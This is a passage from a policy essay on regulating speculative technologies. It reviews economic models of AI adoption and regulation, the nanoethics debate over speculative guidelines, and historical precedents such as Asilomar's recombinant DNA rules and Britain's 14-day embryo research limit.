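Changing that one assumption can reverse the advice. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), which also uses a two-period model, compares learning in a laboratory with learning from real-world use. The draft version (Gans, 2024) gives an example of what a laboratory could miss. Generative AI makes students' work harder to assess and may discourage them at first, but over a longer period it could also give them personal tuition. A short test might therefore lead a regulator to delay something that was not harmful.

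Gans finds that the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt AI faster if society can withdraw it and can learn about it only by using it. If society can learn in the laboratory instead, the prospect of learning doesn't affect how much it should adopt in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects AI to be beneficial on average should hold back under either kind of learning. A pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise allow no AI, may want to allow some if using it is the only way to learn.

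In the two-period example, if society can withdraw the rollout, a single period of use loses money on average once the chance of harm is above 25 percent. The rollout is still worthwhile up to 40 percent when the value of what society learns from it is included. Between 25 and 40 percent, society accepts an expected loss now for the chance of a safe technology later.

But small trials do badly in this model. Gans assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses it. A trial in one-tenth of the economy would then miss the harm nine times out of ten and would be worth 2.8 in the example, compared with 8.2 for a trial that reveals the truth. A trial would have to cover three-quarters of the economy to be worth as much as waiting for a reliable laboratory result. If adoption were irreversible, the best first step would be to adopt AI in two-thirds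 of the economy, and even that would be worth only about 4.7.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper article, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. This may be right, but it depends on the kind of harm. A trial in one hospital out of ten could show how often a diagnostic system misses a tumour, because each patient provides evidence, but not what happens to the training of doctors once every hospital relies on such systems. Anyone proposing a trial should therefore say whether the harm would appear at that scale.

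Preparation can also reduce the harm itself. Gans mentions spending on education, social security and cybersecurity, and notes that such measures may reduce the need to learn. In the example, if they cut a harmful technology's loss per period from 30 to below 20, the irreversible rollout would be worth more than waiting. A government that expects it can't delay a technology has a strong reason to spend on them.

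### Charging for harm or restricting in advance

Even when people know that a technology is harmful, a ban may not be the best response. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) examines a choice between two competing designs for a new technology. Scientists can improve either design, and people learn about a design's harm only by using it. After the first period, a regulator who knows that one design is harmful can ban its use, ban research on it, tax its users or make users and suppliers pay for any harm it causes.

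Gans finds that liability for harm does at least as well as a tax, and that a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst because it prevents scientists from improving the harmful design but leaves people free to use it.

A tax has an advantage over a ban because the technology may improve. Suppose the first version of a design brings benefits of 10 and harm of 15, and a second version would bring benefits of 20 with the same harm. Only the second is worth using. A tax of 15 stops people from using the first version but leaves scientists a reward for developing the second, which a ban on use would remove.

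Liability has a further advantage when a regulator knows that one design is harmful but is unsure about the other. In Gans's model, the regulator can tax only proven harm, so people switch too readily to the design that nobody has shown to be dangerous. If they expect to pay for any harm that appears later, they also take the unknown risk into account.

The ranking holds only if the harm is moderate. Gans accepts that the case for bans becomes stronger if the harm is so great that even an improved version of the technology would not be worth using. Liability also works only up to what the responsible parties can pay, and he calls even the assumption that courts could impose it relatively optimistic.

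The bans in his model also come after the regulator has found a design harmful, so the model provides little evidence about precautionary bans, which governments impose while the harm is still uncertain. It better supports the narrower conclusion that governments should prefer measures whose cost to firms rises and falls with the evidence.

Taxes have another weakness if regulators cannot tell what developers expect. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that a tax equal to the social harm does not produce the best outcome when people hold different beliefs about the risks. They propose first deciding whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then using the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Like the one-tenth trial, this approach depends on how much the test can reveal.

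### When developers know more than regulators

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone has the same information about the danger. In practice, a developer usually learns about its technology before any official does, and it may have reasons to keep quiet. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a regulator who does not know what the developer will discover, how fast, or whether it will discover anything.

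They looked for the policy with the best worst-case result, where the worst case is that the developer learns in the way least favourable to society. Under that policy, the developer pays a fixed fee to begin, faces no further charge as it proceeds, and must stop at a hard limit on how far it develops the technology.

Below the limit, the developer can respond to bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that, given the same beliefs, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. So if the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A charge that rose with every step could distort the developer's decision about when to stop.

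The limit deals with the opposite problem, a developer that remains just hopeful enough to continue. Suppose a harmful technology causes a loss of 30 for society but only 10 for its developer, and a safe one brings each of them a gain of 10. The developer wants to proceed if the chance of harm is below 50 percent, but society wants it to proceed only if the chance is below 25 percent. A developer whose estimate stays at 40 percent will continue although society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, a steady tax on development can lead to losses of any size in such cases.

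If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its beliefs change. This is a good reason to have expert staff, because an official who learns nothing has no basis for raising the limit when the technology is safe. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far development has gone, so a developer that could hide its progress would escape the limit.

### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans, had treated separately. In its model, a firm learns about a technology both as time passes and as it scales the technology up by developing or deploying it further. Scaling up is irreversible. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

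The two-period example can include learning from both research and use. Suppose that a period of research has a one-in-three chance of revealing harm, and that use has an independent chance of revealing it equal to the scale of use. Adoption is irreversible. Waiting for a period is worth 4, and so is adopting everywhere immediately. Adopting at half scale, and then everywhere unless bad news appears, is worth 5. But if the developer bears only a third of the harm, it does best by adopting everywhere immediately. Capping adoption at half scale in the first period would prevent this.

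Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale at each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose, using only the information it has, if it controlled the technology directly. It can rise faster after good news and stay where it is after bad news. The firm may always go more slowly.

Their main result is that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences they consider. A firm may stay below the limit because it has private bad news or wants to keep its options open, and they prove that society does not lose from this caution. The proof assumes that firms are more willing than society to take risks, for example because they keep a large share of the gains or escape part of the harm.

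The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. The regulator therefore does not need anyone to believe a promise about its future conduct. Many policies lack this property. For instance, a government might threaten to ban a technology, then find that the ban would do more harm than good once firms had invested. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumptions, the speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and safe against the worst case.

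They add that slower growth can give society time to reduce the danger, through safety research or new institutions. In the two-period example, society learns whether the technology is harmful but cannot make it safer. If it could, delay would be worth more, provided that someone used the time to do so. The speed limit still has the best guarantee when they add this possibility to the model.

People preparing early could use this result to write a preliminary guideline that states which evidence would justify raising a cap, and a government could adopt the cap itself much later. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor and enforce them. For WBE, nobody has even agreed what "scale" would mean. It could be the number of neurons, the number of copies or the speed at which emulations run, and a cap on one would not restrict the others.

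### What the models leave out

All of these models have a single government or regulator. In the two-period example, waiting is valuable because it prevents harm. If another state rolls out the technology anyway and the harm crosses borders, a country that waits suffers the harm and also gives up the benefits. Waiting is then the worse choice unless the other state agrees to wait too. Models of a deliberate AI slowdown include this rivalry.

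States can also wait too long for each other. Gans points out that a country may learn from technologies that other countries adopt. If a technology's expected harms seem to outweigh its expected benefits, each country would rather watch another country's trial than run its own. Countries may then experiment too little overall, even though each government is acting sensibly for itself. Shared trials and public reporting of results would reduce this problem without requiring states to agree on binding rules.

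The regulators in these models also correctly interpret whatever evidence they have, but real regulators can mistake a safe technology for a harmful one, or a harmful one for a safe one. Suppose that after a period of study a regulator correctly identifies a safe technology with probability a, and a harmful one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth 14a − 6, compared with 4 for the irreversible rollout, so waiting is better only if the regulator is right more than 71 percent of the time. If the regulator is right 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 2.4. Early in a technology's life, when evidence is thin and most experts work for developers, 71 percent accuracy may be hard to reach.

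Some effects may also be impossible to learn about in this way. Gans sets aside the concern that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that laboratory tests or wider use would do much to guide policy on it. If he is right, waiting for evidence about that risk has little option value, and governments have to decide on other grounds.

Finally, the models include no cost for the capacity to regulate. Someone has to run the tests, observe how far firms have gone and enforce a limit or a withdrawal. In the example, waiting is better than an irreversible rollout only if all of this costs less than 4. Making a rollout reversible, with monitoring and the legal power to order a withdrawal, adds only 2 to the value of waiting, so it justifies a smaller budget.

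The government also has to pay these costs before it knows whether the technology will arrive. If the chance of arrival is one in ten, the gain of 4 from being able to wait and learn has an expected value of only 0.4. An office that would be worth funding if the technology were already on sale could therefore be far too expensive when the technology may never exist.

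## Are guidelines for speculative technologies wasted or harmful?

Guidelines for a technology that never arrives still take time to write and debate. In the 2000s, philosophers argued about whether nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, deserved that time.

The word "nanotechnology" covered two very different activities, which Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, calls normal and speculative nanotechnology. Normal nanotechnology produces things like very fine particles and new coatings. Speculative nanotechnology was supposed to produce machines that would build almost anything from individual molecules, or repair ageing human cells. Umbrello notes that the field began with the speculative kind before research moved away from it.

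Some ethicists wanted to create a new discipline, nanoethics, modeled on bioethics. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that nanoethicists had far less to examine than the first bioethicists did. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, doctors had been treating patients for thousands of years and human biotechnology had been advancing for decades.

### The "if and then" argument

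In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) examined debates about enhancing people beyond ordinary human limits. He found that many relied on an if-then sentence, which first suggests that a technology might be possible and then names a consequence that demands attention now. Readers lose sight of the "if" and treat a remote possibility as a present problem.

Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepts this conditional claim, but it easily turns into the claim that anybody who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder. The second claim gives doubters a duty to support the research, although it rests on no new evidence about the biology of ageing.

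Graphs of past progress can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words on a screen. The speed of these systems had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, per minute in 2006. According to the minutes, users might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

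The result depends on what "similar" means. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would exceed a million bits per minute by 2020, far faster than anyone talks. If it kept rising by 38 bits per minute every four years, it would reach only 173 by then, or about 22 letters a minute. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop was too optimistic about the date but right to expect a large improvement. Nordmann's distinction between controlling a device and transmitting thoughts still applies, because the implant reads the brain's signals for moving the mouth and tongue.

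Nordmann also objects that speculative ethics reverses the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to show that the warming is real. He contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that this treats uncertainty as a sufficient reason to take something seriously.

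That example now weakens Nordmann's case. Companies sell general-purpose AI systems, and forecasters routinely consider whether human-level AI will arrive by 2050. He still has a point about the reasoning, since the same argument would have worked for molecular factories by 2050, which look no closer. But anyone who had ignored every possibility that lacked firm evidence would have ignored advanced AI too.

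He favors the approach taken to global warming, where people first established that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarked in 2007 that nobody was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water. Australia and Tuvalu have since signed a treaty that lets Tuvaluans move to Australia as the sea rises, but planning for that future harm was reasonable because the evidence had come first.

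Nordmann argues that speculation takes attention from technologies that already exist. He writes that ethical concern is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures". He would rather direct it to the toxicity of nanoparticles, new materials that he expects to matter as much as plastics did, and deep brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movements and moods.

He accepts some uses of far-fetched scenarios. Philosophers can use them to explore what people value, provided they don't mistake them for forecasts, and anyone can question a vision used to justify currently funded research. By that standard, an ethicist could examine the promises of a funded brain-emulation project today without deciding whether it will succeed.

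### Is ethical attention scarce?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the dispute about speculation was a distraction. In her view, people should work on the problems where they can do the most good, whether or not those problems are current or likely. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an improbable outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Avoiding speculative scenarios would also leave scientists without ethical guidance about where their research might lead.

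Suppose a month of an ethicist's work would reduce a harm that is sure to occur from 100 units to 99, saving 1 unit. The same month spent on a speculative technology would reduce a harm of 100,000 units by 0.5 percent, but the technology has a 1 percent chance of arriving. The expected saving is 5 units, so the month is better spent on the speculative technology. If the chance of arrival is 0.1 percent, the expected saving falls to 0.5 units and the present harm should come first.

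Roache's principle is right, but it is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten. The 0.5 percent figure is at least as doubtful, because a month spent on the wrong design may achieve nothing. An enthusiast can also make a speculative risk outweigh almost any present problem by imagining a larger catastrophe. Nordmann's demand for evidence helps prevent this, though it works better if it requires defensible numbers than if it rules out remote possibilities.

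He also asserts that ethical attention is scarce but doesn't measure what speculation displaces. A philosopher who stopped writing about immortality might not be able to help with nanoparticle toxicity, which needs toxicologists. Research budgets and parliamentary time are easier to redirect. Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that extreme examples can be legitimate in basic moral philosophy, if its principles are supposed to apply even in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, where they do harm when they divert people from more urgent issues. On this view, the scarcity objection is stronger against a parliamentary inquiry than against a philosophy seminar.

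More discussion also brings diminishing returns. Ferrari (2013), in *From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions*, describes a debate that had stopped producing new ideas and often amounted to a checklist of concerns. If the first few papers have identified the main issues, a fiftieth will probably add little, even if the stakes are high.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, but that people must first examine what kind of knowledge it contains. They might distinguish between what experiments have shown, what is only physically possible, and what somebody hopes to build. He would call this work "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics. It asks what a vision means and what it assumes about human beings.

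The label matters because officials expect applied ethics to tell them what to do. They could give a guideline that grew out of exploratory work more authority than its writers intended. Grunwald's approach would let the work go ahead without presenting it as advice.

### Assessment in the dark

People might not be able to judge a transformative technology in advance, even with unlimited time. *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) identifies three difficulties: long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human agency is problematic, and these revolutions reshape culture and perhaps human nature.

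Farming shows how hard it is to judge a technology's long-term effects early on. According to *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a summary of Bostrom's argument, the first farmers' population grew rapidly while their nutrition and quality of life declined, at least initially. Denser populations eventually led to much faster cultural and technological development. An ethicist visiting an early farming village would have seen mostly the bad effects, and might reasonably have advised everyone to go back to hunting.

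Technologies are hard to forecast partly because people react to forecasts. A warning about a technology may discourage one group of researchers from working on it and attract another. A strict guideline that only moves the work to a different country may change who controls the technology without changing whether it is developed.

The third difficulty is that a technology could change the standards people use to judge the result. LessWrong's *Technological revolution*, a short summary of Bostrom's essay, explains that earlier revolutions changed how people dealt with the natural world, whereas future ones might alter mortality, memory or mood directly. People with altered moods might be content with a change that nobody today would choose, so their contentment would be weak evidence that the change was good.

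Bostrom pursues the subject despite these difficulties. His discussion of *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the person instead of the claim, suggests one way to proceed. Scientists constantly rely on what they know about a colleague's honesty and competence, so personal information can help them judge whether a claim is true. They still discourage such arguments because they have learned from experience that unrestricted use turns discussions into feuds.

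People can therefore have good reason to adopt a rule even if they can't predict the cases it will cover. For instance, a guideline for developers to publish failed safety tests relies on knowledge of how firms behave when bad news would cost them money. That knowledge is much older than nanotechnology or AI, and it doesn't depend on what the developers eventually build.

### When technologies change values

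Technology and morality alter each other, which philosophers call "technomoral change." This adds a second uncertainty to the Collingridge dilemma, because people also don't know early on which values they will hold once they have lived with a technology. A guideline written today might protect something that nobody will care about in thirty years.

Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek examined this problem in a 2019 study of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera and a small display. They read online discussions of the device to see how people talked about privacy. The participants were working out what privacy should mean when somebody across the table might be recording them, rather than just checking Glass against a settled definition.

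Kudina and Verbeek recommend studying such changes as they begin, which they consider a modest, evidence-based kind of anticipation. This approach suits technologies that exist at least as prototypes. It helps much less with WBE, because people discussing emulation today can react only to fiction and thought experiments.

Early work is also possible because debates about new and emerging technologies share patterns of moral argument, as Swierstra and Rip (2007) found in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*. Nanotechnology raised a few issues of its own, such as what happens when people delegate decisions to smart devices, but many of the arguments were familiar. Drafters can therefore expect some of the arguments that a future technology will provoke, even if they can't tell which side people will take.

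Changing values are also a problem for those who wait. By the time a technology is common, its users may have adjusted their standards to suit it. Regulators who consult them will learn what they want after living with the technology, but not whether they would have chosen it beforehand. Early guidelines should therefore state the values behind them, so that there is a record of earlier opinions that at least shows what has changed.

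### Hype and cover for incumbents

Guidelines for a speculative technology can also promote it. If an ethics committee publishes a code for mind-reading implants, investors may conclude that somebody is close to making one. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) reports a similar complaint by Nordmann and the philosopher Arie Rip, who said that ethicists tended to go along with the grand visions of a technology's promoters. They also worried that frightening scenarios could give an undeveloped technology an undeserved bad reputation.

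Drafters can reduce both risks by stating what nobody has yet demonstrated and which experimental result would make them withdraw the guideline. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to list a technology's untested assumptions would serve this purpose. A company could still quote the guideline without the list, but journalists and investors could check the original.

Established firms may use early rules to avoid stricter ones and to disadvantage newcomers. A company that has signed a voluntary code can tell parliament that binding rules are unnecessary, and if it helped write the code, it may have chosen requirements that it already meets and newcomers don't. Critics can hold the company to a published code only if outsiders can check whether it complies, which they can't do while the technology doesn't exist.

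### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986, wrote the best-known guidelines for speculative nanotechnology. They came out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, and the institute revised them several times. They covered molecular nanotechnology, in which programmable machines would build products with atomic precision. Drexler had warned that such machines might consume the living world if they could copy themselves and escaped.

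Many of the guidelines therefore dealt with replication. No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should make it depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They should also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the design instead of producing a mutant. The guidelines favoured industry self-regulation and recommended that, where possible, the means of developing the technology be restricted to responsible parties that had agreed to follow them.

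That last recommendation shows how a safety measure can also benefit incumbents. If the machines had been as dangerous as Drexler feared, limiting access would have made sense. It would also have given the first signatories a reason to call their competitors irresponsible.

Nanotechnology instead produced mostly materials, including carbon nanotubes and fine particles, such as titanium dioxide, for sunscreens and coatings. These materials cannot copy themselves and have no blueprints to encrypt. The new danger was that people might inhale or absorb the particles, which the rules on replication did not address. A more general guideline, that developers should consider environmental consequences, did apply, but it did not specify which tests a sunscreen manufacturer should run.

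Even the speculative design changed in 2004, when Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-standing, self-copying machines, because fixed factories could do the work. The most detailed guidelines thus concerned a design that Drexler, its best-known advocate, no longer thought necessary.

No government appears to have adopted the guidelines as rules, but their subject matter did reach American law. A 2003 statute on nanotechnology research called for a study of whether the field needed standards or guidelines, on topics including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and encryption. These topics overlap strikingly with those in the guidelines, though both documents may have drawn on the same public debate. In 2006 the US National Research Council reported that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would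 be able to do, and it recommended experiments. Congress had paid for information-gathering, which was probably the right amount of preparation.

The design principle of making organisms depend on nutrients they would not find outside the laboratory has also proved useful, although it didn't originate in the guidelines. Biologists made such bacteria in the 1970s, and in 2015 two American teams engineered bacteria that depended on an artificial amino acid. The principle works for anything that reproduces and needs feeding, so its usefulness didn't depend on Drexler's machines.

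The guidelines took few resources to write, and there is little evidence that they crowded out other work. The influential 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concentrated on free nanoparticles, so talk of replicators had not prevented attention to toxicity. Such talk may have delayed that attention, but nobody can tell by how much.

### When the critique holds

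Nordmann's critique holds when a guideline depends on the details of a design that nobody has built, as the encryption rule did. It also holds when drafting the guideline takes money or political attention away from work on a known harm, when no finding would persuade the drafters to withdraw it, or when the evidence that the technology is coming comes mainly from its promoters.

The stage of development also matters. Brey (2012) separates research, where scientists study basic techniques, from development, where engineers design devices. During research, people may not yet know what devices will result, so ethical reflection on their consequences may be "wholly speculative". Hannah Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, accepts that ethical analysis is most useful in advance, so that policy doesn't lag behind technology. But she argues on the Oxford Martin School's website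 that abstract examples of idealised technologies can produce only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations.

Maslen's limit is sensible for rules about using a finished device, but too strict for some other preparations. The critique fails when a guideline addresses something people already do, such as collecting brain scans or making promises to funders, or relies on well-established facts about how institutions behave. It also fails when there is measurable progress towards the technology, or when the possible harm is severe and drafting a guideline takes very little work.

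Most work on present AI systems passes these tests, but detailed rules for an untried AI design would fail them. Some guidelines for WBE would pass and others would fail. Sandberg's proposals for treating emulated animals cautiously can guide laboratories that already simulate parts of animal brains, but a voting law for emulated people would have to assume how many copies each person could make, how fast they would run and who would own the computers.

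## What happened when rules came before the technology?

Biologists have made some of the best-documented attempts to write rules early, including for recombinant DNA, research on human embryos, heritable genome editing and mirror life. Researchers could already do the work when colleagues wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA and genome editing. But nobody could keep a human embryo alive for 14 days when Britain set that limit, and nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium. In each case it matters how much people knew, what they adopted, who could enforce it, how they revised it and what it changed.

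### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that the new DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg decided not to go ahead with the experiment.

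By 1973 new methods had made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms. In an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risks. Nobody could have punished a laboratory for ignoring the request, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

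In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most work could resume under one of four levels of precaution, as set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Researchers at the lowest level would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while those at the highest would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments would also use weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants deferred a few experiments altogether, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They described these rules as provisional and expected to tighten or loosen them.

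The scientists reached agreement partly because they feared liability and outside control. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and one lawyer suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

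In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson 1982). The penalty for breaking them was the loss of federal funding. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research by law, but none came to a vote in either chamber.

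Revising the guidelines proved much harder than writing them. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The NIH had promised frequent updates but had no procedure for making them. Environmental campaigners sued, officials had to write an environmental impact statement, and a hearing on the new draft drew 170 letters. The original rules stayed practically unchanged for thirty months.

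Most of the early strictness came from a worry that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could become able to cause an epidemic. Specialists in infectious disease thought this very unlikely, but the drafters had consulted few of them. At Asilomar, a British bacteriologist asked the members of one working group whether they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted to having too little experience. The group's report had considered how unlikely the danger was, but according to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on this, and experts did not dismiss the hazard until a meeting in 1977. Some of the information that would have prevented the mistake was therefore available in 1975, so more research was not the only way to prevent it.

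The new guidelines of January 1979 included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH soon began to relax them. It lowered the precautions for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted nearly all of them in July 1981. Since about 80 percent of studies used K-12, Johnson's chronology implies that most of the field spent five years under rules that turned out to be unnecessary. In 1982 an NIH committee considered making the remaining rules voluntary but voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for NIH-funded institutions.

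Researchers now agree that the recombinant DNA work was fairly safe, so in *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asks what the precautions would have done if the danger had been real. They would have helped, though the weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilisation.

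The lasting benefits were less dramatic. Many molecular biologists had come from other fields and never learned to handle microbes until the guidelines forced them to. The scientists also kept control of the rules and could relax them, which a statute might not have allowed.

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to what its organisers left out. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the organisers excluded biological weapons because they expected the subject to cause alarm, and justified this by citing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly starting a large weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. The NIH committee also cited the treaty in 1982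 when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. An American grant condition would not have stopped a Soviet military laboratory, so the omission probably changed little, but it left participants with more faith in the treaty than it deserved.

Commerce was missing too. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The episode also suggests that the effort succeeded in 1975 because hardly anyone's income yet depended on the technique.

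The public had no part in the decision. Berg drew up the final guest list himself. A group called Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate their field wisely alone, but participants did not formally discuss the letter at the meeting. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the celebrated example of Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world.

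The people left out in 1975 soon became involved, through hearings and local disputes in several American cities. Opponents of the research attacked the way the NIH made its rules more than the rules themselves. Fredrickson, who had to deal with these opponents and was not a neutral observer, calls the reaction dangerous and exploitative. Even so, the thirty-month freeze came about partly because the public was consulted only after the main choices had been made, when objectors could challenge little except procedure.

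### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982 the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider *in vitro* fertilisation, which had produced its first baby four years earlier. The committee also considered whether to allow research on human embryos at all. In 1984 it proposed allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days, and Parliament put this limit into law in 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* that research must stop sooner if the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's axis, and once it has formed, the embryo can normally no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had proposed a similar limit in 1979.

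The committee knew roughly when the primitive streak forms, but it could not determine from biology when an embryo acquires moral importance. Warnock later defended the 14-day limit partly on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a laboratory's records to see whether it kept to the limit, without deciding the embryo's moral status.

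The UK's 14-day rule on embryo research has the strongest enforcement of the four cases. Researchers need a licence from a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and anyone who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years. For a long time no one could exceed the limit, because embryos died in culture after about a week. IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* says the limit was largely theoretical when it became law.

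This changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments because of the rule. Their decision to stop is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that an early rule changed what people did. No American statute imposed the limit on the New York team, but journals, funders and professional societies had adopted the one Parliament set for Britain, and it became the default in many other countries.

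The law's definition of an embryo became outdated sooner than its 14-day limit. The 1990 act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, lawyers had to ask whether the definition covered a cloned human embryo, which is created without fertilisation. In 2001 a judge decided that it did not, so Parliament rushed through a separate ban on reproductive cloning. Higher courts then reversed the judge's decision, and Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008. Similarly, the 14-day limit does not cover structures that researchers grow from stem cells to resemble embryos.

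Pressure to extend the 14-day limit grew once it began to prevent interesting research. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending it to 28 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that supporters hope to learn more about infertility, miscarriage and congenital disorders. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes the same proposal from the British regulator, the HFEA, in late 2024. The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want more work on the first 14 days before any extension. In February 2026 the Nuffield Council announced a Citizens' Summit at which more than 100 people would discuss the rule.

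Parliament has still not changed the 14-day limit, a decade after the experiments that made it matter. The delay comes from the limit's moral basis, not from entrenchment. Evidence that E. coli K-12 was harmless showed that the rules for it were unnecessary, but no experiment could show that an embryo's moral status begins on day 28. People who accepted embryo research because of a firm limit also have reason to feel cheated if the limit moves whenever scientists reach it.

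The limit may nevertheless have helped the research it restricts. In 1985 a large majority of members of Parliament supported a bill to prohibit experiments on human embryos, but it failed for lack of parliamentary time. By 1990 a fixed limit enforced by a regulator gave doubtful members an option they could support, though nobody can know whether a total ban would have passed without it.

### Heritable genome editing

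Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. It became a practical prospect after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of cutting DNA. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt to edit embryos intended for birth. A month later, a Chinese team reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies.

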